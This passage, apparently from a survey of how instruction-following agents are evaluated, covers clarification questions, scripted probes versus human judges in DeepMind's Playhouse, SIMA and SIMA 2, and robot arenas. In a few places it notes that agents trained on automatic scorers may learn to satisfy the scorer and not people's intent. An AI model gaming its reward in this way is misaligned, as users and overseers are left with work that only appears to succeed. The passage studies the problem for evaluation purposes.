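
If an agent asked in 40% of runs and succeeded in 10% of those, but succeeded 80% of the time with full instructions, the gain would be 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 28 percentage points. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that asking any question gets the agent all the missing information. Even under that assumption, the estimated gains came mostly from finishing incomplete work, and most constraint violations remained. An agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. How often agents asked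 and how much they could gain varied more between harnesses than between models, so developers may be able to improve this behaviour without training a new model.

An agent can also fail by asking too many questions. Min and colleagues note that people may prefer to do a task themselves if an agent demands detailed explanations. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks, gives agents a tool for asking the user, and reports both how often agents ask and how much they improve per question. For example, if two questions raise an agent's success rate from 40% to 60%, it gains 10 percentage points per question, while an agent that needs ten questions for the same improvement gains 2.

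How often an agent asks for clarification is, on its own, a poor measure of how well it judges when to ask. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to ask for clarification did so on 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask on 84% of vague and clear instructions combined. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how often they made the right decision.

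The content of the questions matters too. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has an agent interview a simulated client before it builds any software. Its prompt tells the agent to look at the existing code first, keep to one decision per message, and avoid opening with a generic questionnaire. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which missing details affect success on coding tasks and whether users can answer questions about them. Someone who reports that an app crashes may not know which function should handle the error. In LHAW, by contrast, the tool that answers questions has access to the original complete instruction, so it probably has more information about the task than many users would.

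### Scoring without a single right outcome

The lamp example shows how much the scoring rule matters. Suppose again that the lamp starts at 50%, and that the people we consult would accept anything from 30% to 45% as "a little dimmer".

| What the agent does | Exact target of 20% | Accepted range | Credit for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the lamp to 20% | pass | fail | none |
| Sets the lamp to 40% | fail | pass | none |
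| Sets the lamp to 49% | fail | fail | none |
| Asks how dim it should be | fail | fail | full |

The accepted range in the third column is an example of a set of acceptable outcomes, A, that replaces the single reference state. The check passes if the final state is in A. This keeps the test automatic and works well when the outcomes are easy to list. If someone wants "a mug", A can contain every clean mug in the kitchen. AmbiK instead gives each ambiguous instruction one intended reading, so a robot that brings the glass mug is wrong if the hidden intention was the ceramic one, even though many people who say "a mug" would be happy with either. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that a request like "Bring me something sweet" has several valid answers.

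When an instruction asks an agent to dim the screen slightly, it is hard to decide which brightness settings should count as correct. If the screen starts at 50%, a range that includes 49% would reward the agent for a change nobody could see. The acceptable range also depends on the starting brightness, and different people would set different limits. A setting's score could therefore be the share of people who accept it, so a setting accepted by eight out of ten people would earn 0.8. This requires asking people about each task once, after which the check can run unattended.

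Sets of outcomes don't help when the possible readings conflict. If "delete the old database" could refer to either of two databases, putting both deletions in the set A would reward a reckless guess. The agent should ask which one is meant, and the score has to give credit for asking, which most current tests don't do. In AM-Bench, an agent that stops to ask hasn't completed the task, though Huang and colleagues record its question separately and accept that waiting can be appropriate. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* lists credit for clarification and safe abstention as a next step.

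If a test gives credit for asking, an agent could earn it by asking every time. The test therefore needs to include some clear instructions and deduct marks when the agent asks about them, as AmbiK's pairs allow. It should also look at what the agent asked. AmbiK records only whether a method would ask, so "Which mug?" and "What is coffee?" would get the same score. A stricter test answers the question and checks whether the agent then does the right thing, but this needs a person or a simulated user to reply, and simulated users tend to be more forthcoming than people.

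Giving full credit for asking about the lamp seems too generous. Dimming it is quick and easy to reverse, so a sensible assistant would turn it down a bit and let the person say "more" if necessary. The person's reaction would tell the assistant what it would have learned by asking. Tests that end after a single instruction can't give credit for this, because the person never gets to react.

People can judge all these cases, at least in principle, without anyone defining "a little" in advance. The person who asked can accept 40%, object to a pointless question and change their mind on seeing the result. But human judgement is too slow for large training runs, and two people may judge the same result differently. To save money, researchers often have someone else watch a recording. That viewer can see whether the light dimmed, but has to guess whether it dimmed enough for the person who asked.

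## Scripted probe tasks and human judgement in DeepMind's Playhouse

Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team tested one family of agents using scripted checks, people who watched recordings, and people who gave the instructions themselves. Its papers therefore show how far the three methods agree. The agents are long out of date, but anyone who relies on scripted scores still faces the question of how well those scores match human judgement.

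### Setters and solvers

*Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) describes the Playhouse, a simulated house whose rooms, furniture and toys change from one session to the next. Two players each control a robot and type messages to each other. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries out the instructions or answers the questions. The agent learned by imitating the solvers in recorded games between people, and it took the solver's role in tests.

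In a prompted game, the setter saw a cue such as "Ask the other player to lift something" and made up an instruction to suit the room. The cue often came with an extra condition, such as using shape words. In a free-form game, setters chose the task themselves, though the team wanted these tasks to resemble the prompted ones. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes prompting as a compromise between free play and templated scripts. People who play freely might settle into a few habits and skip the simple requests that an agent has to master first. Templated scripts would prevent this, but the researchers considered it impossible to think of every script in advance.

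By 2021, the team had recorded about 310,000 five-minute games containing 778,808 different instructions. Setters gave about four instructions per game, so there were roughly 63 different sentences for every 100 instructions. The goals vary far less than the wording, because most come from a short list of prompts (25 in the team's last paper). The team wrote these prompts to elicit certain skills and words in what *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) calls "desirable proportions". An agent's success rate in the Playhouse therefore applies to this game and its mix of requests, not to what people would ask of a robot at home.

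Before people's words reached the 2020 agent, software corrected their spelling with a custom table that also changed "almirah" to "wardrobe" and "casio" to "keyboard". The agent's results are therefore weak evidence of how it would have handled unusual wording.

### How the probe tasks work

The team also wrote six scripted probe tasks to test the agents, but didn't use them for training. These are the rules from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, with the scores of human players and of the best agent at the time:

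| Probe | Instruction | Passes if | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go near the X | the agent gets within 1 m of X in 30 seconds | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Lift | Lift an X | the agent raises an X above 1 m and picks up nothing else first | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Position | Put an X near a Y | any X is within 1 m of any Y | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Colour | What colour is the X? | the reply is on a list of accepted answers | 0.73 | 0.57 |
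| Existence | Is there an X in the room? | the reply is the right "yes" or "no" | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Count | How many X are there in the room? | the reply is the right number | 0.85 | 0.28 |

For the lift task, a program chooses an object, such as a teddy bear, waits up to ten seconds and sends the instruction. The agent scores 1 if it raises a teddy bear above one metre, and 0 if it picks up anything else first or two minutes pass. The team typically ran each agent through 1,000 episodes of a probe.

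The word "lift" does not imply a height of one metre and, as with "a little dimmer", there is no correct value. Most people would say that someone holding a teddy bear at waist height had lifted it, and it is unclear what the rule should be for a table.

The Position check's one-metre rule for "near" has a similar problem, because it would accept a ball inside a box as well as one next to it. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) points out that someone who wants a ball close to a box probably wants it next to the box, although inside the box would be closer.

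The human scores show how much such rules matter. Players got no feedback, so someone who put a toy down 1.2 metres from the bed would have thought the task was done and moved on. Human raters who watched people carry out other people's instructions marked more than 90% of the attempts as successful.

Answers to questions are no easier to check, because a script rejects any correct answer that the programmer didn't foresee. People might call a blue object "light blue", "cyan" or "sky blue", for example. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that correcting the scoring of the Count probe changed scores by up to 30%, although the agent's behaviour was the same.

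People can also accept results that the setter didn't have in mind. In one game from 2020, the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver lifted a blue keyboard, which was also next to the table, and the game counted as a success. A script that had stored the aeroplane as its target would have counted this as a failure.

In 2020, the probes still seemed to be a good substitute for human judgement. The table compares four versions of the agent, each with one more training method than the last. The probe score is an unweighted mean over the six tasks.

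| Training | Mean probe score | Success according to people watching recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.28 | 20% |
| Plus extra tasks, such as matching sentences to images | 0.45 | 37% |
| Plus a learned reward for acting like a person | 0.52 | 47% |
| Plus replays of human setters | 0.57 | 57% |

Both columns put the agents in the same order. With only four agents, this would happen by chance one time in 24. Individual probes were less reliable, and Count alone would have put the best agent third.

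### Live evaluation

The team judged all other measures against live evaluation, in which a person plays the setter for five minutes, gives an average of 3.5 instructions, and reports whether the agent succeeded. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, each agent went through about 2,200 such episodes, or more than 180 hours of play and about 7,700 instructions. The 2021 agent, MIA, succeeded just over 70% of the time with setters who weren't trying to make it fail, which was three quarters of the success rate of human solvers.

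If all 7,700 results were independent, a success rate of 70% would have a standard error of half a percentage point. The scores were less stable than that, because they varied between setters and between sessions with the same setter.

The setters' habit of giving weaker agents somewhat easier instructions also distorts comparisons. The team doesn't report the size of this effect, but a made-up example shows how it works. Suppose a strong agent completes 90% of easy instructions and 60% of hard ones, and a weak agent completes 70% and 30%. If both receive equal numbers of easy and hard instructions, they score 75% and 50%. If setters instead make 70% of the weak agent's instructions easy, its score rises to 58%, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 17. More episodes wouldn't correct this, because the agents would still receive different mixes of easy and hard instructions.

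### The Standardised Test Suite

The team built the Standardised Test Suite to give every agent the same instructions. They chose 16 categories of behaviour, some taken directly from the setters' prompts, and found ten scenarios for each in a month of games between people. None of these games were in the training data. They used their own judgement to include easy and hard scenarios in every category.

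To run a scenario, the simulator restores the recorded game and replays it. During this context period, the agent sees what the human solver saw, while the software makes it repeat the solver's actions. The replay stops at the takeover point, which might come just after the setter has typed "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". The agent then acts by itself for a fixed time. In one failed attempt at this scenario, the agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it.

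The simulator records ten of these continuations per scenario, or 1,600 per agent. Human annotators skip through the videos and place one marker on each, at the first success or failure. An agent that fails and then corrects itself counts as having failed. The agent's score is the share of continuations marked as successes.

This took less than a sixth of the human time that live evaluation needed. The team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer annotators.

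The ten repetitions reduce the effect of randomness in the agent's behaviour but don't add instructions. For a score of 70%, treating all 1,600 continuations as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If success rates vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for predicting performance on new scenarios of the same kind is about 2.5 points. This variation matters less when comparing two agents on the same scenarios, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out.

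### What the human scores mean

People who took the solver's role in the suite succeeded only about 73% of the time on average. The team reviewed 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as failures, and found these causes:

| Cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The player made no attempt | 25 |
| The player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player couldn't control the robot | 2 |
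| The annotator was very strict | 15 |
| The player's answer was ambiguous | 15 |
| The annotator marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

The last three rows, which the team attributes to the annotators, account for 41% of the failures. Some annotators rejected a row of potted plants because the plants were lying on their sides, and others penalized a solver for typing an unnecessary message. The players' 73% score reflects these mistakes as well as players who sometimes didn't try. An agent that reaches 73% has matched those players, but expert players could get close to 100%.

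The annotators' balanced accuracy on a set of reference episodes was close to 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of true successes that annotators mark as successes and the share of true failures that they mark as failures. If both rates are 90% and s is the true success rate, then

observed success = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

A true difference of 10 points between two agents would appear as 8 points, but the better agent would still tend to score higher. The formula can't be exactly right, because it would cap a perfect player's score at 90%. Annotators probably make most of their mistakes on borderline attempts, and an expert produces few of those.

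### Limits of the replayed scenarios

A version of MIA without vision did reasonably well on questions but failed nearly all the instructions that required movement. Some questions have only a few likely answers, and the agent had learned from its training data which ones were common. Similarly, in the 2020 results, an agent without vision scored 0.56 on the Existence probe, where guessing gives about 0.5, and zero on Lift. A score that combines questions with physical tasks therefore gives some credit for guessing, in both the suite and the probes.

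The suite can't test two-way dialogue, because the setter does nothing after the takeover point. If an agent responds to "put the ball in the box" by asking which ball, it gets no answer. Nor can the agent hand the setter an object. The gap is serious because MIA did sometimes ask clarifying questions, and could get credit for them in live evaluation. The team suggests testing each turn of a recorded conversation as a separate scenario, but admits that an agent might take a real conversation in a different direction. The method also needs a world that software can reset exactly, which rules out physical robots and makes it hard to use in commercial video games like those where DeepMind later tested its SIMA agents.

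### What the correlations show

To compare the suite with other measures, the team calculated how well each one ranked agents in the order given by live evaluation. The Spearman rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and dᵢ is the difference between agent i's two ranks, assuming no ties. Identical orders give 1, and opposite orders give −1. If five agents rank A, B, C, D, E by one measure and B, A, C, E, D by the other, four of them have moved by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

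| Measure | Rank correlation with live evaluation | Pairs of agents in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.46 | about 66% |
| Scripted probe tasks | 0.64 | about 73% |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | about 81% |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the scores follow a bell curve, and chance would give 50%. Log probabilities measure how well an agent predicts what people did in recorded games. They rank agents poorly because they weight every moment equally, even though players do nothing in most moments and the moment when a player grasps an object may determine whether the task succeeds.

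The p-values in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (0.045 for log probabilities and 0.003 for probes) imply that the team compared about 19 agents. With that many agents, the usual 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.26 to 0.85 for the probes and 0.56 to 0.92 for the suite. The suite's advantage is plausible, but the difference of 0.17 between the correlations could be partly due to chance.

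A test can rank agents well and cover very little, so a correlation of 0.64 doesn't measure how much the probes cover. The agents were mostly variants of MIA that had more or less training data, a larger or smaller network, or a missing part. An agent trained on a sixteenth of the data will probably be worse at almost everything, so nearly any test will rank it low. The paper mentions the psychologist Charles Spearman, who showed in 1904 that people's scores on separate tests tend to go together, even on tests as different as telling two tones apart and doing mental arithmetic. A tone test might therefore rank pupils fairly well by their arithmetic without including any arithmetic.

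A rank correlation also depends only on the order of the scores, so even a measure with ρ = 1 could predict success with people very badly.

A check that ranks agents well may still give different results from human raters on individual attempts. In 2020, the team trained a model to predict from video whether human raters would mark an attempt at a physical task as successful. Across many versions of the agent, the predicted success rates closely followed the human ones, with an R² of 0.92. But on individual attempts by the best agent, the model's balanced accuracy was 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of its mistakes evidently cancelled out in the averages.

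A low correlation doesn't prove poor coverage either, because noisy scores and badly chosen thresholds also reduce the correlation. These results do show how useful each measure was for choosing between agents in this family.

The team found that the probes stopped being informative once agents passed a certain level of competence. Weak agents differ in basic abilities, such as recognizing a ball and picking it up, which the probes measure well. Strong agents mostly have these abilities, so they are more likely to differ in abilities the probes leave out, such as building a tower or understanding a roundabout description. Errors in the checks also matter more when the agents' scores are close together.

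Part of the decline is purely statistical, because any correlation tends to fall when the things compared become more alike. For an ordinary correlation r and a straight-line relationship, it becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

if the spread of live scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was. With r = 0.64 and u = 0.5, r′ is 0.38. If we kept only agents whose live scores were half as spread out, the probes would therefore look much worse even if they measured each agent as well as before. This makes it hard to tell how much of the decline comes from poor coverage, but a developer choosing between two good agents has the same problem whatever the cause.

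### Training on human feedback

A better test of coverage is to train an agent on the probes and see whether it gets better at what people ask it to do. The team did this in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja et al., 2022), a paper mainly about training agents on human judgement. To collect those judgements, they had raters watch recorded games and mark the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. The raters made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

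They then trained a reward model, which gives each moment t of a game a value U(t) for how well things have gone so far. If a rater marked progress between moments t₁ and t₂, the later moment should have the higher value. The model treats the probability that a person prefers the later moment as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(t₂) − U(t₁))))

so a rise of 2 in U corresponds to a probability of 88%. The agent's reward at each step is the change in U, and the total over an episode is U(end) − U(start). No one has to define "near" or "lift" in code. Raters can also reward behaviour that the probe checks have no way to credit, and the guidelines told them to mark a relevant question such as "The white or the red one?" as progress.

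The agent was first trained by imitation, then practised on replays of recorded setters. Its success rate on the Position probe roughly doubled over imitation alone, and its scores rose on all six probes, although their checks had never been used to reward it. It also did better on a new version of the test suite. In live evaluation it succeeded 89% of the time, which the paper gives as 92% of the human rate in one place and 93% in another. For this agent, probe scores and human judgements changed in the same direction.

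The team trained one agent with the probes' own checks as rewards. It did well on the probes but poorly in the new test suite, where people judged its attempts at instructions from human setters. A developer who relied on the probes alone would have considered this agent a success.

The new suite has 162 scenarios, drawn at random from games in which setters tried to give the agent instructions it would struggle with. The paper lists them all, so it is possible to estimate presence coverage. By a rough count, about 30, or less than a fifth, fit one of the six probe templates. Counting every request to put something on, in or under something else as a Position task raises the share to about a third. Almost 40 instructions involve making rows, towers, circles or other arrangements, which no probe tests. A few require things the agent presumably couldn't do, such as "Eat two fruits which are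 in pantry room". Because setters were looking for difficult requests, these shares probably underestimate how well the probes match ordinary instructions in the game.

Missing task types may not be the only reason the agent did poorly. It practised on templated sentences and earned rewards by meeting hard-coded thresholds, while the other agent practised on people's sentences and earned rewards based on people's judgements. The two agents therefore differed in goals, wording and standard of success. Training a third agent on the templates with the learned reward model would help separate the effect of the thresholds from the effect of the instructions.

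The feedback method also has limits. The replayed setter can't react to what the agent does, so the agent can't practise using the answer to a question. Raters may favour visible short-term progress over a necessary detour. The reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have seen, so a better agent needs new ratings.

The team collected such ratings for one task, building towers. Setters received a general prompt and added their own details, such as which objects to use and where to put the tower. According to DeepMind, success rose from 28% with imitation alone to 57% after one round of feedback and 72% after a second, compared with 61% for human players. This took about 121,000 episodes, far more than most developers could collect for each kind of instruction people might give.

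A model that imitates human setters is a cheaper source of instructions. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, agents that practised with these artificial setters did as well in live evaluation as agents that practised on replays of human setters. The two groups did equally well on an older set of scenarios with easier instructions, but the agents trained with artificial setters did significantly worse on the 162 difficult scenarios. The artificial setters may have produced too few difficult requests, and the human setters in the live evaluation evidently didn't give enough difficult requests to reveal the difference.

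## Human-rated evaluation in commercial games and on robots

DeepMind's software could read the position of every toy in the Playhouse, but commercial games don't give researchers this kind of access. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows instructions in games such as *Valheim* and *No Man's Sky*. The researchers often had to show people a recording to find out whether SIMA had done what an instruction asked. These people decided what counted as success but didn't choose the instructions.

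### Three ways to score a game

SIMA sees the same screen as a human player and uses a keyboard and mouse. A game may keep track of its own quests, but it has no record of whether a player has obeyed "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". Abi Raad and colleagues therefore combined three methods:

| Method | Where they used it | What it can judge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the environment's state | research environments, including the Playhouse | outcomes a programmer can define in advance | "lift the green cube" |
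| Reading on-screen text | *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim* | events the game announces | "collect wood" |
| Human raters | commercial games | anything a viewer can see in a recording | "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay" |

Reading text is cheap, while human raters are the slowest and most expensive option.

Each rater had played the game for at least 16 hours, and typically five of them judged each recording. If each rater were right 90% of the time, roughly as often as the Playhouse annotators, and their mistakes were independent, a majority of five would be right 99% of the time. But extra raters can't correct a mistake they all share, and these raters all followed the same strict rule: they had to mark an attempt as a failure if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

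The rule affected the results when experienced players attempted a set of *No Man's Sky* tasks. The players succeeded 60% of the time, SIMA 34%, and a version of SIMA that received no instructions 11%. The raters didn't know that some recordings showed people. One cause of failure was opening the starship menu before recharging the mining beam, which was the task, though someone who wanted the beam recharged probably wouldn't mind. The rule is useful because an agent that tries many things will sometimes do the right one by accident. But the percentages measure success by the researchers' standard, as applied by raters, and a player who made the request might judge differently.

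### A human judge and a researcher's list

The team wrote the instructions for the raters' tasks around a list of common English verbs, to which they added verbs that came up during play and in their own tests of the agent. Each task pairs an instruction with a saved game to start from. Including the automatically scored tasks, there were 1,485, from "jump" to "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing".

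Abi Raad and colleagues describe this as grounding the evaluation in the distribution of natural language. The list makes it likely that common words appear in the test, but a verb's frequency in English is a poor guide to how often players would use it with an assistant. "Say" and "think" are among the most common verbs, and few players would need an agent to do either. A verb also doesn't specify the goal, since "get" could begin a request for raspberries or one to get everyone home before dark. The team mostly trained SIMA on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out, so a request to build a house by the lake was beyond its intended scope.

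Using human raters therefore changed how success was judged, but not the goals or the wording. Adding more raters can't show how the agent would handle requests that aren't on the list.

The team could have made a better comparison using their own training data. In some of it, one player told another what to do, as in the Playhouse, and the team sorted the training instructions into clusters. Comparing the proportions of those clusters with the proportions in the test would have measured frequency alignment with paid players, who are a closer match to real users than a list of verbs. The team would have had to leave out the instructions that players wrote afterwards to describe what they had just done, because those record what people do in a game, not what they ask for. DeepMind's earlier Standardised Test Suite took its instructions directly from games between people.

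### SIMA 2 in familiar and unfamiliar games

DeepMind built the next version of the agent on its Gemini model. *SIMA 2* reports results for two levels of novelty. In games the agent had trained on, every test began from a saved game that was not in the training data, although the menus, maps and items were familiar. Raters judged tasks in six of these games, again with five ratings per recording, and programs scored the rest.

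By both methods, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the original SIMA and came close to experienced players. The players would have done better without the time limits, some of which were as short as three seconds. The time limits also affect what counts as success, and someone asking for help in a game would often be willing to wait longer than three seconds.

The second level used two games absent from training: *ASKA*, in which the player builds a Viking village, and *Minecraft*. Programs scored both, so the measured results in the least familiar games involved no human raters. For *Minecraft*, the team took 50 fighting, gathering or crafting tasks from MineDojo, a benchmark with 1,581 programmatically scored tasks, and ran each from 15 starting configurations. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories, while the original SIMA did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting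 a spider.

The figure of 26 describes how many kinds of task the agent can complete, but not how reliably. If one success in 15 attempts is enough for a category to count, an agent that succeeds just 5% of the time on every task would be expected to reach

50 × (1 − 0.95¹⁵) ≈ 27 categories.

SIMA 2's success rate was higher than 5%, since it beat the original agent by more than 10 percentage points. But a player who asks for coal cares about the chance of getting it on that attempt, which the number of categories doesn't measure.

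For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. They succeeded on about 19% of their first attempts at 16 of the MineDojo tasks and 32% at 25 *ASKA* tasks. The team counted only first attempts because people learned how the game worked within two or three tasks. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, since people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly. The comparison also sets a low standard, because a player who wants help probably knows the game already and would expect more from an assistant than a beginner's first try.

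SIMA 2's developers report no success rate for some of its most interesting abilities. It went to the right building when told "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato", interpreted an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree, and can ask a question when a request is ambiguous. The developers selected these demonstrations. Szot and colleagues' household robot performed much worse when given roundabout descriptions like the tomato one, so it would be useful to know how often SIMA 2 gets them right.

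### Tasks that Gemini sets and scores

SIMA 2 also practised without people. One Gemini model proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from the current state of the game, and SIMA 2 attempts it. Another Gemini model scores a recording of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success and unnecessary actions lower the score. The agent then trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The first model can also use the agent's results to focus its instructions on the agent's weak skills.

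To test the scoring and training separately, the team first used a fixed set of *ASKA* tasks that came from people, such as "Gather the berries". At first, the agent reached a score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it did so on all of them and averaged a higher score than people who had played *ASKA* for several hours. But the scores came from the same model that had supplied the rewards, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that model scores highly. Having human raters judge the same recordings would be a useful check.

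A test of the full cycle provides better evidence. After the agent had practised on tasks that Gemini proposed, members of the team gave it instructions for the early stages of *ASKA*. It built a shelter within an hour, considerably further than it had got before the practice.

The team adjusted the scoring prompt until its results matched people's preferences between pairs of recordings. *SIMA 2* describes no similar check on the proposed tasks and gives no evidence that they resemble what players would ask for. There is reason to expect a difference. Gemini picks tasks that the agent can probably do, favours those that exercise its weak skills, and in this experiment was prompted to focus on progress in the game. Players may ask for things that are impossible, easy or pointless. Training on a different mix can still be reasonable, since extra practice on weak skills may be the quickest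 way to improve. But success on Gemini's tasks can't show how well the agent would serve players unless someone compares those tasks with players' requests.

Such a comparison looks feasible. For an earlier stage of training, the team placed paid participants in random game states and asked them to explore and suggest tasks. Gemini could propose tasks from the same states, and researchers could calculate how far the proportions differ between the two sets of tasks or train a classifier to tell the sets apart. The researchers would need the participants' original suggestions, because the team removed tasks that a person couldn't finish within a time limit.

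### From fixed contests to evaluators' own instructions

Researchers had combined human judges with fixed tasks before SIMA. BASALT, a contest first held in 2021, asked teams to build *Minecraft* agents for tasks whose success is hard to define in code. The organizers described four tasks in ordinary language, according to the *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the organizers ranked the 2022 entries from human judgements using TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates players' abilities from match results.

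In the 2021 contest, the three winning teams had similar overall results but did well on different tasks. The organizers regard this as support for their choice of tasks. It also means that giving one task more weight could have changed the winners' order. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset of BASALT demonstrations and evaluations, compares TrueSkill with other ways of scoring the agents, but no scoring method can show how well agents handle requests that aren't among the tasks.

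*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets evaluators choose the tasks. An evaluator at one of seven universities requests two robot models from a central server, which selects them at random and doesn't identify them. The evaluator places the robot wherever they like, arranges some objects and writes an instruction. The two models attempt it in turn, from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which they prefer and explains why.

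The preferences contain information that a success check would miss. Evaluators regularly gave both models the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently.

With a free choice of tasks, though, one pair of models may face a much harder task than the next. A common way to rank competitors, the Bradley-Terry model, ignores this. It treats the probability that model A beats model B as σ(θ_A − θ_B), where θ is a model's ability and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Atreya and colleagues instead assume that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden groups of tasks, and calculate

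P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ × σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τₜ) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τₜ)]

Here νₜ is the share of comparisons in group t, τₜ is the group's difficulty, and ψ adjusts for a model being unusually good or bad at that group. Each term is the probability that A succeeds and B fails.

Suppose model A has an ability of 1 and model B has an ability of 0, with no special strengths. On a task of difficulty 1, A succeeds 50% of the time and B 27%, and exactly one succeeds in half of comparisons. On a task of difficulty 4, A succeeds 5% of the time and B 2%, and exactly one succeeds in about 6% of comparisons. Most comparisons on hard tasks therefore provide little evidence about which model is better, and the formula prevents them from making A and B look equally good.

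### Does a fixed list predict the results?

Atreya and colleagues also tested whether a conventional, fixed list of tasks would have ranked the models correctly. After each of 612 comparisons, they had the evaluator run the other five models on the same task, for 4,284 attempts in total. They ranked the models by average progress over all these attempts and used this as the reference. The ranking from the conventional test, which had 17 tasks and 44 attempts per model, agreed with the reference considerably less well than the ranking from the evaluators' pairwise comparisons did.

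This comes close to directly testing whether researchers' tasks predict performance on instructions that other people choose, but it favours the pairwise method. The pairwise comparisons come from the same tasks as the reference ranking, and two of the seven attempts at each task count in both. The conventional test was used to predict results on tasks it didn't include. It also took place in fewer settings, so its poorer agreement with the reference ranking could be due to the list of instructions, the narrower range of settings, or both. The number of attempts is a less likely explanation, because about 100 pairwise comparisons, or 200 attempts, were enough for a good ranking.

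*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design on a larger scale. Its evaluators are full-time hired operators working in places such as homes, offices, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China.

| | Atreya and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | people at universities | up to 30 hired operators |
| Locations | 7 institutions | 124 sites |
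| Types of robot | 1 | 4 |
| Models | 7 | 8 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 612 | 5,699 |

The models included three general-purpose ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) and five vision-language-action models. None completed more than 13% of its attempts in any of six categories, such as stacking things or handling cloth. MolmoAct2 was the best vision-language-action model in every category. Its expected score against an average competitor was 58% to 77%, counting ties as half a win, but it completed only 6% to 13% of its attempts.

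Misunderstood words are unlikely to explain most of these failures. The general-purpose models are very good at interpreting ordinary requests but still failed most tasks, even though two of the three made more progress on average than the specialized models they competed with.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested models on fixed tasks, five for each type of robot. They first trained the specialized models on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded in the same place as the test. On a Franka robot arm, π0.5 completed 84% of its attempts and MolmoAct2 54%, although MolmoAct2 had done better on the operators' own tasks. The training probably accounts for much of the difference between 84% and the low success rates on the operators' own tasks, so these results don't isolate the effect of letting operators choose. They do show that success on a few practised tasks poorly predicts success on the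 tasks operators think of. On a humanoid robot, no model completed any of the five fixed tasks.

### How evaluators differ from users

Evaluators who write their own instructions set both the goals and the standard of success, but they are still asking in order to test the robot. An operator who tells a robot to fold a towel doesn't need a folded towel, so the instruction is elicited even though nobody told the operator what to ask for. Nguyen and colleagues also ask for tasks that are feasible with the objects at hand, which excludes the impossible requests that real users sometimes make.

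Atreya and colleagues consider it an advantage that evaluators can adjust their tasks to what current robots can do. This keeps the comparisons informative but makes success rates hard to compare over time. If robots improve and evaluators respond with harder instructions, the success rate could stay the same while users get much better results.

The robots' success rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On tasks that operators rated from 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, the robots succeeded 30.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. With the same robots and judges, the overall success rate would be about 28% if nine in ten tasks came from the easier group and the rest from the harder one, but about 16% if each group supplied half the tasks. The statistical model that Nguyen and colleagues use for their ranking corrects for difficulty, so operators who prefer hard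 tasks don't unfairly lower a robot's position. Forecasting how often a robot would satisfy its users also requires knowing how difficult their requests are, and operators who are paid to test robots may choose a very different mix.

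## Disagreements between automatic checks and human judges

Researchers can study the standard of success separately from the choice of tasks by comparing an automatic check's result with a person's judgment of the same finished agent run. The goal, the wording and the agent's actions are then the same for both.

### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a run that the check passes but a person rejects, and a false failure is the reverse. Both names are accurate only when the person is right, which isn't always the case.

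The two errors can cancel out in the average. Here is an invented example with 100 runs:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Check fails | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The success rate is 60% whether runs are scored by the automatic check or by human judges, but the two verdicts differ on 40 runs. An agent trained on the automatic check would get a third of its rewards for work that people reject.

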